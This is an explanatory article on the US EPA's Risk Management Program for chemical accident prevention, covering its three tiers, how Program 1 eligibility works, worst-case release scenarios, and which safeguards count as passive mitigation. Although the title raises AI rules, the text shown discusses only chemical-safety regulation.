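# Passive and active safeguards in the EPA's Risk Management Program, and whether AI rules should draw the same line

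## What is the EPA's Risk Management Program?

The Risk Management Program (RMP) is the US Environmental Protection Agency's set of rules for preventing chemical accidents at fixed sites such as refineries, fertilizer depots, refrigerated warehouses and water works. The EPA wrote the rules, found at 40 CFR Part 68, under section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1990. They apply to any site that holds more than a set amount of a listed toxic or flammable substance. The operator must calculate how far a bad release could reach, keep a five-year accident history, prepare for emergencies and file a summary with the EPA. Most operators must also run a formal accident-prevention program. The requirements vary across three tiers, and a process's tier depends partly on how far the operator calculates a release could reach.

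### What Congress required

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* for its 2024 amendments traces the law to serious accidents in the 1970s and 1980s and names three. In 1976, a chemical plant near Seveso, Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of nearby residents. In 1989, an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. Congress first responded in 1986 with a statute on emergency planning and the public's right to know about local chemical hazards, then addressed accident prevention in 1990.

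The 1990 amendments divided the work between two agencies. Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, to write a standard to protect employees from chemical releases. OSHA issued it in 1992 as the Process Safety Management standard. Section 112(r) gave the EPA the wider job of protecting human health and the environment, including people outside the facility.

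Section 112(r) required the EPA to list at least 100 substances that could cause death, injury or serious harm if they escaped, and to set a threshold quantity for each. The agency also had to write "reasonable regulations" for preventing, detecting and responding to accidental releases. Those regulations had to make every site with more than a threshold quantity prepare and carry out a risk management plan with a hazard assessment, a prevention program and a response program. The hazard assessment had to estimate how much could escape and the effects downwind, including on people. It also had to cover the previous five years' releases and evaluate the worst case. The statute has no formula for the worst case, so the EPA had to supply one.

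Congress also let the EPA treat sites differently according to their size, location and type of operation, which is the legal basis for the three tiers. The agency's first proposal, in 1993, did not include them. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says the EPA's updated analysis found that the 1993 version would have severely affected small businesses. The agency asked for comments on tiering in 1995 and adopted it in the final rule of June 1996. Operators filed their first plans in June 1999.

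The EPA has amended the rule several times since, amid shifting politics. In February 2026 it proposed to withdraw or loosen much of what it had added in 2024, and it took comments until May 11, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* page. The proposal would change the provisions on outside audits, safer-technology reviews and public access to information, among other things, but not the three tiers or the worst-case calculation.

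### Which sites the program covers

The program applies to sites that have a covered process, which is any activity involving more than the threshold quantity of a listed substance. The EPA lists toxic and flammable substances separately and sets a threshold for each substance. "Activity" includes use, storage, manufacturing, handling and movement around the site, so a tank that nobody touches for months can be a covered process.

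About 11,510 facilities were subject to the rules in August 2024, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program Requirements and Petitions to Modify the List*, a 2025 paperwork filing. The number changes weekly as sites register and drop out. In the EPA's breakdown of the 11,740 facilities active at the end of 2020, only 1,502 were chemical manufacturers. The largest group was agricultural distributors and wholesalers, with 3,315, followed by food and beverage makers, some of which run large ammonia refrigeration systems, with 1,571. Another 1,439 were government-owned water and sewage works, and 156 were in petroleum and coal products, the category that includes refineries.

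### The basic terms, at a water works

For example, many town water works disinfect with chlorine, which suppliers deliver as a pressurized liquid in one-ton steel containers. The threshold quantity for chlorine is 2,500 pounds, so a works with a single 2,000-pound container would stay outside the program, but adding a second container beside it would bring the works in.

The operator must then analyze a **worst-case release scenario** using prescribed assumptions. The analysis assumes that the largest single vessel or pipe loses its contents in a light wind and stable air, which let the gas drift a long way before it thins out. At the water works the largest vessel is one container, so the scenario releases 2,000 pounds of chlorine, no matter how many containers are in the room.

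The gas spreads until it is too dilute to do serious harm, a limit called the **endpoint**. For a toxic substance, the endpoint is a concentration in air. The rule sets chlorine's at 0.0087 milligrams per liter, or about three parts per million. For a flammable substance, the endpoint is a level of blast pressure or heat. The result of the scenario is the distance from the vessel to the endpoint. The operator draws a circle with that radius around the vessel because the wind direction can't be known in advance.

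The next step is to look for **public receptors** inside the circle, which are offsite places where members of the public could be exposed, such as homes, schools, hospitals, offices or parks. A water works usually has many of them nearby.

The **alternative release scenario** is a second accident that is more likely than the worst case. At the water works, this might be a leaking valve or a failed connection between a container and the feed line. It is mainly useful for planning, since firefighters are far more likely to face a leaking valve than a container that empties all at once. EPA's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (Part 68) covers the two scenarios in separate sections, and only the worst case affects the choice of tier.

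Worst-case circles can be very large. In Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026), a group of health and environmental organizations quotes a news report on the plan that a Philadelphia refinery had filed before it burned in 2019. The plan's worst-case scenario was a release of 143,262 pounds of hydrofluoric acid in ten minutes, with a toxic cloud that could travel more than seven miles and affect over a million people. The comments also cite the EPA's 2016 analysis for the figure of 177 million Americans living within at least one worst-case zone. That figure measures how many people live near these chemicals, but it is a poor guide to how many are likely to be hurt, because a real cloud would cover only the downwind part of a circle and most releases are much smaller than the worst case.

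### The three Programs

The EPA calls its tiers Program 1, Program 2 and Program 3, and Program 1 has the lightest duties. An operator assigns each covered process to a tier, so a single site can have processes in more than one.

| Tier | Which processes | Main duties | Facilities, end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | No public receptor within the worst-case distance, and no accident with specified offsite harm in the past five years | Worst-case analysis, accident history, limited emergency-response duties | 660 |
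| Program 2 | Processes that fit neither of the other tiers | Also an alternative scenario, a management system and a streamlined prevention program | 3,975 |
| Program 3 | Not eligible for Program 1, and either subject to OSHA's standard or in one of ten listed industries | As Program 2, but with a fuller prevention program, nearly identical to OSHA's | 7,105 |

The last column counts facilities, not processes, and the EPA gave each facility the highest tier of any process on the site. A gas plant with one Program 3 unit and several isolated Program 1 tanks appears once, under Program 3. The 660 therefore understates how widely operators use Program 1, perhaps considerably at big sites. By the EPA's figures, refineries with hydrofluoric acid units average 16 processes each, compared with about two at chemical manufacturers.

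The table by industry shows how much location matters. Of the 660 Program 1 facilities, 300 were in oil and gas extraction, which has many sites far from any town. Only 6 of the 1,439 government-owned water and sewage works were in Program 1.

The duties differ most between Program 1 and the other two programs, because Part 68 doesn't require a prevention program for a Program 1 process. A Program 2 process needs one that covers safety information, a hazard review, operating procedures, training, maintenance, compliance audits and incident investigations. Program 3 adds, among other things, a formal procedure for reviewing changes to equipment before anyone makes them, a safety review before start-up, and permits for welding and other "hot work". For a new site, the EPA estimates that the paperwork for a prevention program takes 7 to 188 hours, depending on the size and type of business.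 The estimate excludes whatever the site already has to do for OSHA and the cost of the safety work itself.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes the tiers as based "directly or indirectly" on the threat to the community and the environment. The line around Program 1 is a direct test of whether the worst-case release would reach the public. The line between Programs 2 and 3 depends mostly on whether OSHA's standard applies, which produces some odd results. Federal OSHA has no authority over state and local government employees, so in states where it enforces the standard itself, a city-owned water works with chlorine falls into Program 2, while a privately owned one with the same equipment falls into Program 3.

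### The plan and the program

The EPA uses the abbreviation RMP for both the risk management program and the risk management plan. The program is the set of rules, and also the safety work an operator does to comply with them, such as training, maintenance, and hazard reviews. The plan is a summary of this work that the operator submits to the EPA. An operator could file a good plan and run a poor program, which is one reason the EPA and state agencies inspect sites and require records to be available there.

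Every plan contains basic facility information, an executive summary, a five-year accident history, emergency response data, and at least one worst-case scenario for each type of listed substance on site, toxic or flammable. For Program 2 and 3 processes, the operator adds alternative scenarios and a description of the prevention program. The operator must update the plan at least every five years, and sooner after certain changes. For example, the operator must revise it before bringing in a new listed substance above its threshold, and within six months of a major change to a process.

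Plans go to the EPA through an online system, and the agency makes them available to state and local governments. Section 112(r) also lists the Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigates chemical accidents, as a recipient. Local emergency planners use the plans to prepare for accidents, and regulators use them to choose which sites to inspect.

In 1999, Congress limited public access to the parts of the plans that describe offsite consequences, as Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) explains, and the EPA leaves those parts out of the database it releases. A resident can learn from the database that the water works stores chlorine and whether it has had an accident, but not how far the operator thinks the gas could travel. That distance helps to set the site's tier, so it is hard for neighbors to check whether the tier is right.

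### Credit for a safeguard

That distance depends on what the operator may assume about the plant's safeguards. Suppose the water works keeps its chlorine in a closed building, with a scrubber that draws in leaking gas and neutralizes it. If the operator may assume that both work, very little chlorine escapes in the worst case and the circle is small, but if the operator has to assume that neither works, the circle may cover half the town.

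Credit means permission to count a safeguard when calculating a figure like this one. It can change the operator's legal duties as well as the figure. If a school is the only public receptor inside the circle and a credited safeguard shrinks the circle so that it no longer reaches the school, the process may qualify for Program 1, in which case the operator no longer needs a prevention program under Part 68.

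In the worst-case calculation, an operator may take credit for passive mitigation but not active mitigation. Passive mitigation is equipment, such as a dike or an enclosure, that limits a release without human, mechanical or other energy input. Active mitigation, such as a scrubber or a water spray, needs that input to work.

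## How does a process qualify for Program 1, the lightest tier?

A process must meet three tests to qualify for Program 1. Its worst-case distance must be short, it must have gone five years without serious offsite harm, and its operator must have coordinated emergency procedures with local services. A process that meets all three qualifies even if it is in an industry that the EPA would otherwise place in Program 3.

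The tests are now in paragraph (j) of section 68.10, as *§ 68.10 Applicability* shows in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations. Many of the EPA's published answers to operators' questions cite 68.10(b), where the tests were in the original rule. The EPA later put new compliance dates ahead of the tests, which moved them to (g) and then to (j). The old answers are still useful because they describe the same three tests. But the EPA hasn't corrected every cross-reference in the rule. The definitions of Programs 2 and 3 still cite paragraph (g) for Program 1, though (g) now lists duties that operators must meet by May 2027. The EPA's 2026 proposal includes a section on incorrect numbering.

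### The accident-history test

In the five years before the operator submits its plan, the process must not have had a release that led to an offsite death or injury, or to response or restoration work at an offsite environmental receptor. This applies whether the harm came from the substance itself, its reaction products, or the blast or heat of an explosion or fire.

EPA's *Applicability of Program Levels*, a 2004 guidance chapter for operators, defines an injury as any effect that requires hospitalization or medical treatment beyond first aid. Someone kept overnight in a hospital for observation after a release counts as injured even if doctors find nothing wrong. Environmental receptors are natural areas such as parks, forests, wildlife refuges and federal wilderness. Restoration work there might include collecting dead animals, removing contaminated soil or replacing plants. Evacuations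 and orders to stay indoors do not count against a process under this test.

Each process has its own accident record, so an accident at one does not disqualify another on the same site. EPA's *Can a newly-constructed process that has no accident history qualify* confirms that a new process can also enter Program 1. The test requires only an absence of accidents, with no minimum period of operation, so a new process's eligibility depends almost entirely on the calculated distance.

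Reducing the hazard after an accident with offsite consequences does not immediately qualify a process for Program 1. The EPA's *Can a process qualify for Program 1 if it has had an accident?* describes a site that had such an accident three years ago. The operator then cut the quantity in storage, and the worst-case release no longer reaches any public receptor. The EPA says the process must still wait until five years after the accident. The operator therefore carries the heavier duties for two more years, although the same process would qualify at once if it were new.

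After an accident hurts someone offsite, the EPA waits for a period without another such accident before it relies on a new calculation predicting that releases from the process can't cause harm there. This seems harsh, but it fits the purpose the EPA gives for the test. EPA's *Differences in accident history between Program 1 eligibility and the hazard assessment* describes the accident record as a "confirmation" that releases can't cause harm offsite, so the record is a check on the calculation.

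The same reasoning explains why onsite deaths don't count. A process could qualify for Program 1 after an explosion that killed three employees, as long as the explosion caused none of the listed harm offsite. The operator must still report the explosion in the separate five-year accident history required for every covered process. That history includes onsite deaths, injuries and significant property damage, along with offsite evacuations and sheltering. The EPA collects this information because an accident that harms only workers can reveal safety problems that might later harm the public.

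These two positions aren't fully consistent. If an onsite death is a warning about future offsite harm, it seems relevant to whether the process needs a prevention program. The EPA's answer works only if the worst-case distance is reliable, so that a release from even a badly run process can't reach the neighbors. It also leaves worker protection to OSHA, whose standard covers only some Program 1 processes. In one example from the guidance chapter, a terminal stores 500,000 pounds of toluene diisocyanate, a toxic liquid, in tanks that OSHA's standard doesn't cover. The tanks qualify for Program 1 because their worst-case release reaches no offsite receptor, so the EPA's prevention program doesn't apply to them either.

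### The receptor test

The worst-case distance must be less than the distance to any public receptor. The operator may count passive barriers when calculating the worst-case distance. The distance to the nearest public receptor depends on which places count as receptors.

The EPA generally treats a place as a public receptor if one can reasonably expect members of the public to gather there routinely, at least some of the time. "The public" means everyone except the site's own employees and contractors, so the factory next door is a receptor. A vacation home counts even if it is empty all winter, and so does a toll plaza. Farmland generally doesn't count, but a field where workers come every harvest does. A neighbor's property can be fenced and still count if people are regularly there. If the operator buys that property and keeps the public out, it stops being a receptor, so an operator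 with enough money can reach Program 1 without changing anything about the tank.

Roads don't count as public receptors, according to EPA's *Are roads considered public receptors?*, because the definition doesn't include them. The guidance chapter explains that people travel on roads and don't typically gather there. A busy highway could therefore run through the worst-case circle of a Program 1 process. The EPA does tell operators to consider nearby roads when they coordinate with emergency services. The accident-history test also gives drivers some protection, because it applies to injuries anywhere offsite. If a gas cloud crossed the highway and put a driver in the hospital, the process would lose its eligibility, but only after the harm had happened.

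The distance test for Program 1 has no safety margin. EPA's *Assigning program level 1 if a public receptors is just beyond distance* gives the example of a process with a worst-case distance of 0.3 miles and a nearest receptor at 0.32 miles. The agency warns that dispersion models only estimate the worst-case distance, and that the true distance could be longer or shorter. It advises the operator to use the higher Program level if a government survey map can't distinguish the two points. On the most detailed of these maps, at a scale of 1:24,000, the gap of about 100 feet is roughly a twentieth of an inch. That is enough to distinguish the points, so the process may go into Program 1.

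This advice addresses uncertainty in the map but not in the model, where the uncertainty is probably larger. The rule's worst-case assumptions already provide a margin, which is a fair defense for most releases, but they don't make the model any more accurate over the last 100 feet.

Whether a process qualifies depends largely on the substance and how the operator stores it. The EPA warns that a toxic gas under pressure will generally have a worst-case distance of several miles, so a process that uses one is unlikely to qualify unless it is very remote, or perhaps enclosed. This helps explain why so few water works are in Program 1. A process that keeps ammonia liquid by refrigeration alone has a good chance of qualifying if the ammonia would spill into a diked area, even at many times the threshold quantity. A process with up to about 20,000 pounds of a flammable substance other than hydrogen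 will probably qualify if there are no receptors within about 400 yards.

The size of the largest vessel also matters. In one of the guidance examples, a distributor keeps 80 drums of isopropylamine in a warehouse, which together exceed the 10,000-pound threshold. The worst case is an explosion involving a single drum, whose effects would reach about 88 yards. The nearest receptor is another industrial site 150 yards from the warehouse, so the process qualifies.

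### The coordination test

The operator must also have coordinated its response procedures with local emergency planners and responders. If the site has toxic substances and its employees won't respond to a release themselves, this means the local emergency planning committee must include the site in its community response plan. If the site has only flammable substances, the operator arranges the response with the fire department. The plan the operator files with the EPA must give the name and phone number of the agency involved.

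This test does little to sort processes into tiers, because operators must coordinate with local emergency services at every Program level. It ensures that firefighters know about a process even if the operator has no prevention program.

### What a Program 1 operator must do

eCFR's *§ 68.12 General requirements* lists four duties specific to Program 1:

- Analyze the worst-case release, document that the nearest public receptor is beyond the distance, and submit the scenario in the plan.
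- Complete the five-year accident history and submit it.
- Make sure that response actions are coordinated with local agencies.
- Sign a certification.

The certification repeats the results of the receptor and accident-history tests and states that "no additional measures are necessary to prevent offsite impacts from accidental releases." It also warns public emergency responders not to enter the area within the endpoint distance unless they have arranged entry with the site's emergency contact. A Program 1 release can still kill people at close range, and firefighters are among those most likely to go there. The signer attests that the information is true to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry.

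The operator must keep records that support the claim that a process qualifies, including the choice of vessel, the assumptions behind the release, the method for calculating the distance and the data on receptors. Program 1 takes more work than the other tiers in one respect, because an operator must run a worst-case analysis for every process it places there, while Programs 2 and 3 usually require only one analysis for all toxic substances and one for all flammables.

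Program 1 exempts a process from much more than it requires. The operator can skip the alternative scenario, management system, prevention program, emergency response program and exercises that apply to the other tiers. It also avoids most of the duties the EPA added in 2024, because the agency attached them to the prevention programs. These duties include backup power for equipment that monitors for releases, outside audits, and analysis of the root causes of accidents, all due by May 2027.

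That part of the gap may soon narrow. According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026), one option in the current proposal would remove the 2024 audit provisions, and another would limit them to sites with two reportable accidents in five years. The basic prevention programs would remain. The law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of 2026 (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

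An operator may choose a higher tier for a process that qualifies for Program 1, perhaps to show the community that it has a full safety program. The EPA warns that regulators may then enforce all the requirements of the higher tier.

### How processes reach Programs 2 and 3

A process that fails any of the Program 1 tests goes into Program 3 if OSHA's standard covers it or if it belongs to one of ten listed industries, which include pulp mills, petroleum refineries, plastics and pesticides. The EPA chose these industries because accident data showed that a relatively high proportion of their sites had reported releases. The remaining processes go into Program 2.

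The industry category applies to each process rather than the whole site, so a refinery's wastewater plant needs its own code. Operators can't split up a single process to keep part of it in a lower tier. If one tank in a group of connected vessels belongs in Program 3, the whole group does.

OSHA coverage puts a process in Program 3 only if the process has already failed a Program 1 test. In one place, the guidance contradicts both the rule and its own instructions from a few pages earlier. It says the toluene diisocyanate tanks would be in Program 3 if OSHA's standard applied to them, even though their worst-case release reaches nobody offsite.

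### How a process loses the tier

A process stays in Program 1 only while it meets the tests. Under section 68.10(m), an operator whose process no longer meets them must comply with the requirements of the new tier and update its plan. The update is due within six months of the change, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule, *§ 40.68.190 Updates*. Separate deadlines apply to revisions of the distance calculation (section 68.36, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 68.36*) and to new accidents (EPA's *After a reportable accident, do I have to revise my RMP?*).

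| What happens | What the operator must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No significant change | Review and update the distance calculation | At least every five years |
| A change at the site that could reasonably double or halve the distance | Redo the calculation and revise the plan | Six months |
| Any change that alters the tier | Meet the new tier's duties and update the plan | Six months |
| A reportable accident | Add it to the accident history | Six months |

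A process can lose its Program 1 eligibility through no action of the operator. In the EPA's main example, a developer builds homes inside the worst-case circle of a Program 1 process. The operator then has six months to build a prevention program and file a plan documenting compliance with Program 2 or 3.

Under these deadlines, a process can stop qualifying for Program 1 without the operator noticing for years. Suppose a process has a distance of 0.3 miles and a house stands at 0.32 miles. The operator installs a larger tank, and the true distance grows to 0.45 miles. The process no longer qualifies, but the distance has grown by only half, so section 68.36 doesn't require a new calculation within six months. An operator who doesn't recalculate voluntarily could miss the change until the next five-year review. New homes are even easier to miss, because they aren't a change at the site and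 the operator has to notice them. In Programs 2 and 3, operators must also update their plans after changes that require a revised hazard review, but Program 1 has no hazard review.

### Location and the sharp line

The tier depends on location at least as much as on safety. A neglected tank in the desert can qualify if it hasn't hurt anyone offsite, while a tank beside a school can't, however good its maintenance, operator training and inspections are. This is defensible because the EPA's task is to protect people outside the fence, and a prevention program would do little for them if nobody lives, works or gathers within reach of the worst-case release. But eligibility doesn't measure how well the operator runs the process, and it can change when a neighbor builds a house.

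The line also separates cases that are nearly alike. Two identical tanks, one with a house just inside the circle and one with a house just outside it, pose almost the same risk to the public, yet only the first tank's operator needs a prevention program. Any tiered system has cutoffs, and the cautious worst-case assumptions make a mistake near this one less dangerous than it looks. Still, operators near the line have a strong reason to shorten the calculated distance.

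Some ways of shortening the worst-case distance make the public safer, such as using smaller vessels or building a dike. Others may change only the calculation. The EPA lets operators use its published methods or do their own modeling, so an operator who narrowly misses the cutoff could try a different model and get a shorter distance for the same tank. A better scrubber may well prevent a disaster but doesn't change the tier.

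## Which safeguards count as passive in the worst-case scenario?

An operator may count a safeguard as passive mitigation only if it works without human, mechanical or other energy input and can withstand the event that caused the release and still do its job. The first requirement comes from the definitions in section 68.3 of the EPA's Part 68, and the second comes from section 68.25(h). Most of the agency's rulings on particular devices follow from the first requirement, but a few are hard to reconcile with either. The rule separately gives credit for a written limit on how much a vessel may hold, even though such a limit depends entirely on people.

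### What the definition covers

In Part 68, the EPA defines mitigation as activities, technologies or equipment that capture or control a substance "upon loss of containment." To count as passive mitigation, a safeguard must therefore act after the substance has left its vessel, as well as pass the energy test. A device that only makes an escape less likely isn't mitigation, even if it uses no energy.

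Part 68 also has a similar term, "passive measures," for design features that reduce the frequency or consequences of a hazard without energy input. Its examples include dikes, blast walls, and the design of pressure vessels. A thicker tank shell is therefore a passive measure but not passive mitigation, and facilities cannot count it in the worst-case scenario.

The EPA's short answer to operators, *What measures qualify as "passive mitigation"?*, lists building enclosures, dikes and containment walls. The EPA also named catch basins and drains for liquids in the preamble to the 1996 rule. All of these limit a release by physically obstructing it.

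A dike is a low wall or bank around a tank. Spilled liquid evaporates from its surface, and the operator must normally assume that the liquid spreads until it is one centimeter deep. At that depth, 10,000 gallons would cover nearly an acre. A dike holds the same liquid in a smaller, deeper pool, so less of it evaporates each minute.

A building also counts as a passive safeguard, because it slows the escape of gas to the outside air. Without one, the operator must assume that all of a toxic gas escapes in ten minutes, which at the water works means 200 pounds of chlorine a minute from a one-ton container. If the container is indoors, the operator may use a lower rate for the gas that gets outside.

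The rule limits the credit for passive safeguards with some substances. If a site keeps a gas liquid by refrigeration alone, a dike counts only if the spilled pool would be more than one centimeter deep. *Offsite Consequence Analysis*, an EPA guidance chapter, explains that the agency's analysis found shallower pools boil away so quickly that operators should treat them as gas from the start. So the same dike could count when the tank is full but not when it is nearly empty.

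In 1999 the EPA amended the worst-case rules so that operators could treat flammable substances like toxic ones when calculating the quantity released. If a dike surrounds a refrigerated flammable gas, the operator can now assume that only the part that evaporates in the first ten minutes explodes. For a flammable gas under pressure, the operator must assume that the whole quantity explodes, and the paragraph on these gases lacks the building exception that applies to toxic gases. The difference makes sense, because a building that traps a flammable gas can make an explosion worse.

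### Surviving the accident

The survival test excludes barriers that would fail along with the vessel. In the 1996 preamble, the EPA required that a passive system keep working during and after an event that might break a vessel or pipe, such as an earthquake, a storm or an explosion. If a flood would wash away both a tank and the loose earth bank around it, the bank shouldn't count.

EPA tells operators in *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario* that they need not identify a cause for a toxic release, and that the cause would not affect the analysis anyway. But if operators never have to decide what broke the tank, it isn't clear what the dike has to withstand.

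One possible reading is that the barrier only has to withstand the release itself. A dike would have to take the force of a whole tank emptying at once, and a chlorine building would have to handle a sudden rush of gas. At room temperature, 2,000 pounds of chlorine makes about 11,000 cubic feet of gas, more than a small chlorine room holds, so the room must let some of it out without breaking. The 1996 preamble suggests a stricter reading, under which the barrier must survive anything likely to break the tank. A brick chlorine building near an active fault might meet the first standard but not the second, because an earthquake could break both the tank and the building.

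The wording of section 68.25(h) fits either reading, and an operator who wants a shorter distance will prefer the looser one. Section 68.39 provides some check by requiring the operator to keep a record of any passive mitigation in the worst-case calculation and its expected effect on the quantity and rate of the release. An inspector can use that record to question whether the barrier would survive.

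Both tests concern what a barrier does in an accident, and neither requires it to be permanent. An operator can knock a gap in a dike to let a truck through. The credit for the dike should then end, but the operator has to submit a new calculation within six months only if the change could reasonably be expected to double the distance.

### Scrubbers, sprinklers and valves

In its answer on passive mitigation, the EPA also says that fire sprinklers, water curtains, valves, scrubbers and flares don't qualify because they all need human, mechanical or energy input to function.

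Most of the safeguards on the list clearly depend on something else to work. A scrubber needs fans to draw in the gas and pumps to circulate the liquid that neutralizes it. A water curtain, a row of nozzles that spray a wall of water to knock down a gas cloud, needs water pressure and a person or sensor to start it. Sprinklers also need water pressure. A flare, which burns off escaping gas, needs a flame that is already lit and pipes that carry the gas to it.

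Active safeguards don't count in the worst-case scenario, however reliable they are. During the original rulemaking, a few commenters asked the EPA to count active systems that were unlikely to fail, such as those with backups. The agency declined, noting that explosions had destroyed the pipes that supply water for fighting fires. Even a scrubber with two fans and its own generator therefore gets no credit.

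Valves are a less obvious case. Many need a worker or a motor to close them, but an excess-flow valve closes when fluid moves through it too fast, and a fail-safe valve typically has a spring that shuts it when the power goes out. Neither needs an outside energy supply at the moment of the accident, yet the 1996 preamble lists both as active systems, along with scrubbers and flares. The EPA could reasonably argue that a spring or a rush of fluid is a mechanical input, and that anything with moving parts can stick.

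Whether an automatic valve counts as passive rarely matters when the worst case is a release from a tank, because the scenario assumes that the tank itself has lost its contents, and a valve on the outlet pipe can't prevent that. The classification could matter more when the worst case is a release from a long pipeline that an automatic valve would divide into sections.

Sites often have both kinds of safeguard in the same place. When calculating the worst-case distance, the operator of the water works may count the building around the chlorine but not the scrubber inside it.

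### Double walls, buried tanks and additives

EPA's *Double wall tanks and "passive mitigation"* states that a double-walled tank does not count as passive mitigation, even though it uses no energy. The agency reasons that passive mitigation generally limits the harm after a loss of containment, while a double wall prevents the loss.

This follows the definition but describes only part of what a double wall does. If the inner wall leaks and the outer wall catches the liquid, the outer wall works much like a dike, only closer to the tank. A better defense of the ruling is that the worst case begins with the vessel failing. If both walls are part of the vessel, the operator can't assume that one fails and the other holds.

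The EPA treats underground storage more leniently. A salt dome is an underground salt formation in which companies hollow out caverns to store fuels and chemicals. The EPA's *Worst-case release scenarios for salt domes* says operators should treat a dome like an underground tank. If either is deep enough, the agency regards it as "passively mitigated or prevented from failing catastrophically," and the operator should then evaluate a failure of the connected piping.

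The second half of that phrase describes the same quality that disqualifies a double wall, so the two rulings appear inconsistent. The exception for salt caverns is still sensible, since it is hard to think of an accident that would empty one into the air within minutes. But that argument relies on likelihood, which operators generally may not consider in the worst case. They have to assume that an ordinary tank fails, however unlikely that is.

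Some refineries use hydrofluoric acid to make ingredients for gasoline, and it posed a different problem. The acid can form a fine mist that travels a long way. One refinery had a proprietary additive that, in tests, greatly reduced the mist and so the distance the acid traveled. The refinery asked whether the additive counted as passive mitigation, since it was always in the process and did not need to be activated.

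The EPA declined to count the additive as passive mitigation in *Acid aerosol reducing additive as passive mitigation*, but it gave the refinery another way to get a shorter worst-case distance. Because the additive makes the acid on site a mixture, the refinery can apply the rules for toxic mixtures and model how the mixture would actually spread. Unlike a dike or building, which limits where a release goes, the additive changes what escapes.

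Treating the additive this way means the survival test doesn't apply to it, because an explosion can't separate the additive from the acid as easily as it can flatten a wall. The operator must show that the mixture behaves differently from the pure acid. Operators may also adjust for the ground under a spill. If it isn't paved or smooth, they may use its real surface to calculate how far the liquid would spread, even if nobody put the rough ground there for safety.

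### Written limits on quantity

The worst-case calculation starts from the largest amount in any one vessel or pipe, and the operator may account for administrative controls. In its guidance on calculating distances, the EPA (1999) describes these as written procedures that limit how much a vessel or pipe may hold at one time. If a tank can hold 100,000 pounds but the site's procedures cap it at 60,000, the operator may assume a release of 60,000 pounds.

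Administrative controls can also raise the figure. The EPA's description includes procedures that let a vessel occasionally hold more than usual, such as during a maintenance shutdown. If the same site allows 80,000 pounds in the tank at those times, the scenario has to use 80,000.

A written limit would fail the energy test because it works only if people follow it. It still counts in the worst-case scenario because the rule applies it when setting the release quantity, before the passive mitigation tests. In 1995, the EPA considered two other approaches that ignored written limits, one based on the vessel's full design capacity and the other on past or projected maximum inventories. A few commenters warned that administrative controls can fail and lead to a larger release, but most supported giving credit for them.

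EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* still gives the same two reasons for crediting written limits: they have been reliable historically, and crediting them encourages more sites to use them. The 1996 discussion gives no failure rates to support the reliability claim, so it is hard to say how much weight that reason deserves.

A stronger argument, which the EPA doesn't make, is that a limit on quantity takes effect before the accident begins. If a tank holds 60,000 pounds when it splits open, no power failure or panicking worker can add to that, whereas a scrubber has to start and keep running during the accident. But overfilling can itself cause a release, and the EPA includes overfilled vessels among the accidents that operators should consider for the alternative scenario. In that case, the written limit has already failed, and the tank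 holds more than the worst-case calculation assumed.

If a site exceeds the quantity in its analysis, the EPA considers it in violation of the rule unless the operator revises the written limit, updates the analysis and submits a new plan. A site that breaks its own limit is therefore penalized only if someone finds out.

Some limits also reduce the worst-case quantity less than they first appear to. A site may keep a tank half empty so that workers can pump another vessel's contents into it in an emergency, a practice the EPA has praised. But the EPA also requires the scenario to include any amount that workers might add during an emergency or shutdown, so the tank may have to be counted as full. A low limit on the tanks can also make another vessel the largest on site. The EPA warned in 1996 that a railcar or tank truck, which counts as part of the site while it is unloading, might hold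 more than any of the tanks.

### Alarms and closed valves

An alarm that sounds when a tank is too full does the same job as a written limit, but the operator cannot use it to justify a smaller release quantity in the worst-case scenario. The EPA's *Are Mechanical Controls Considered Administrative Controls?* acknowledges that alarms may limit how much a vessel holds, but excludes them because administrative controls are, by definition, written procedures. In 1996 the EPA also said that a written procedure provides a backup if a mechanical control fails.

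SAFTENG's *Are Mechanical Controls Considered Administrative Controls?*, a safety practitioner's commentary, calls the ruling "just sad." The writer accepts that administrative and engineering controls are technically different, but objects that the EPA would reject an engineered interlock that can automatically stop a tank from filling and accept only a written procedure.

The objection is fair as a matter of engineering, since few people would trust a written limit over a device that shuts off the pump. But the ruling probably makes little practical difference to such a site, which can write down the level at which the interlock trips, adopt that as its limit and get the credit. It is stranger that a site with the same written limit and no interlock gets the same credit.

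EPA's *Do the quantities of interconnected vessels need to be aggregated* considers two vessels joined by a pipe with a closed valve. The operator does not have to add their contents together, because the worst case covers a single vessel or pipe and leaves out whatever might drain into it from connected equipment. The answer does not depend on the valve holding, so it should be the same if the valve were open.

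The EPA had considered adding the amount that could drain from connected equipment, but decided against it because the calculation would be complex and the extra material would probably make the release last longer without making it much faster. That is plausible for a toxic liquid, which evaporates from a pool at a rate that depends mainly on the pool's area. But a longer release can also mean a longer exposure for people who live nearby.

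Operators still have to use a smaller vessel as the worst case if it is hotter, under higher pressure or nearer the site boundary than the biggest tank, and its release would reach farther offsite.

### Active systems in the alternative scenario

The rules are more lenient for the alternative scenario, a more likely accident that operators must also analyze for Program 2 and 3 processes. Under section 68.28(d), they may count active mitigation, which needs an energy input to work, as well as passive mitigation. As in the worst-case scenario, the mitigation must be able to withstand the event that triggered the release and still work.

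The EPA first proposed that operators assume active systems fail in this scenario too. It changed its position in 1995, and in the final rule it agreed that it was unrealistic to assume that equipment a site had installed specifically to deal with a catastrophic release would fail.

The survival test is also easier to apply here, because the operator can choose a specific accident. The EPA suggests accidents such as a split transfer hose, a leaking pipe joint, a failed pump seal or a punctured shipping container. If a hose splits at the water works, the operator may count the scrubber because it should be unharmed, but not if the accident is an explosion that also cuts the power.

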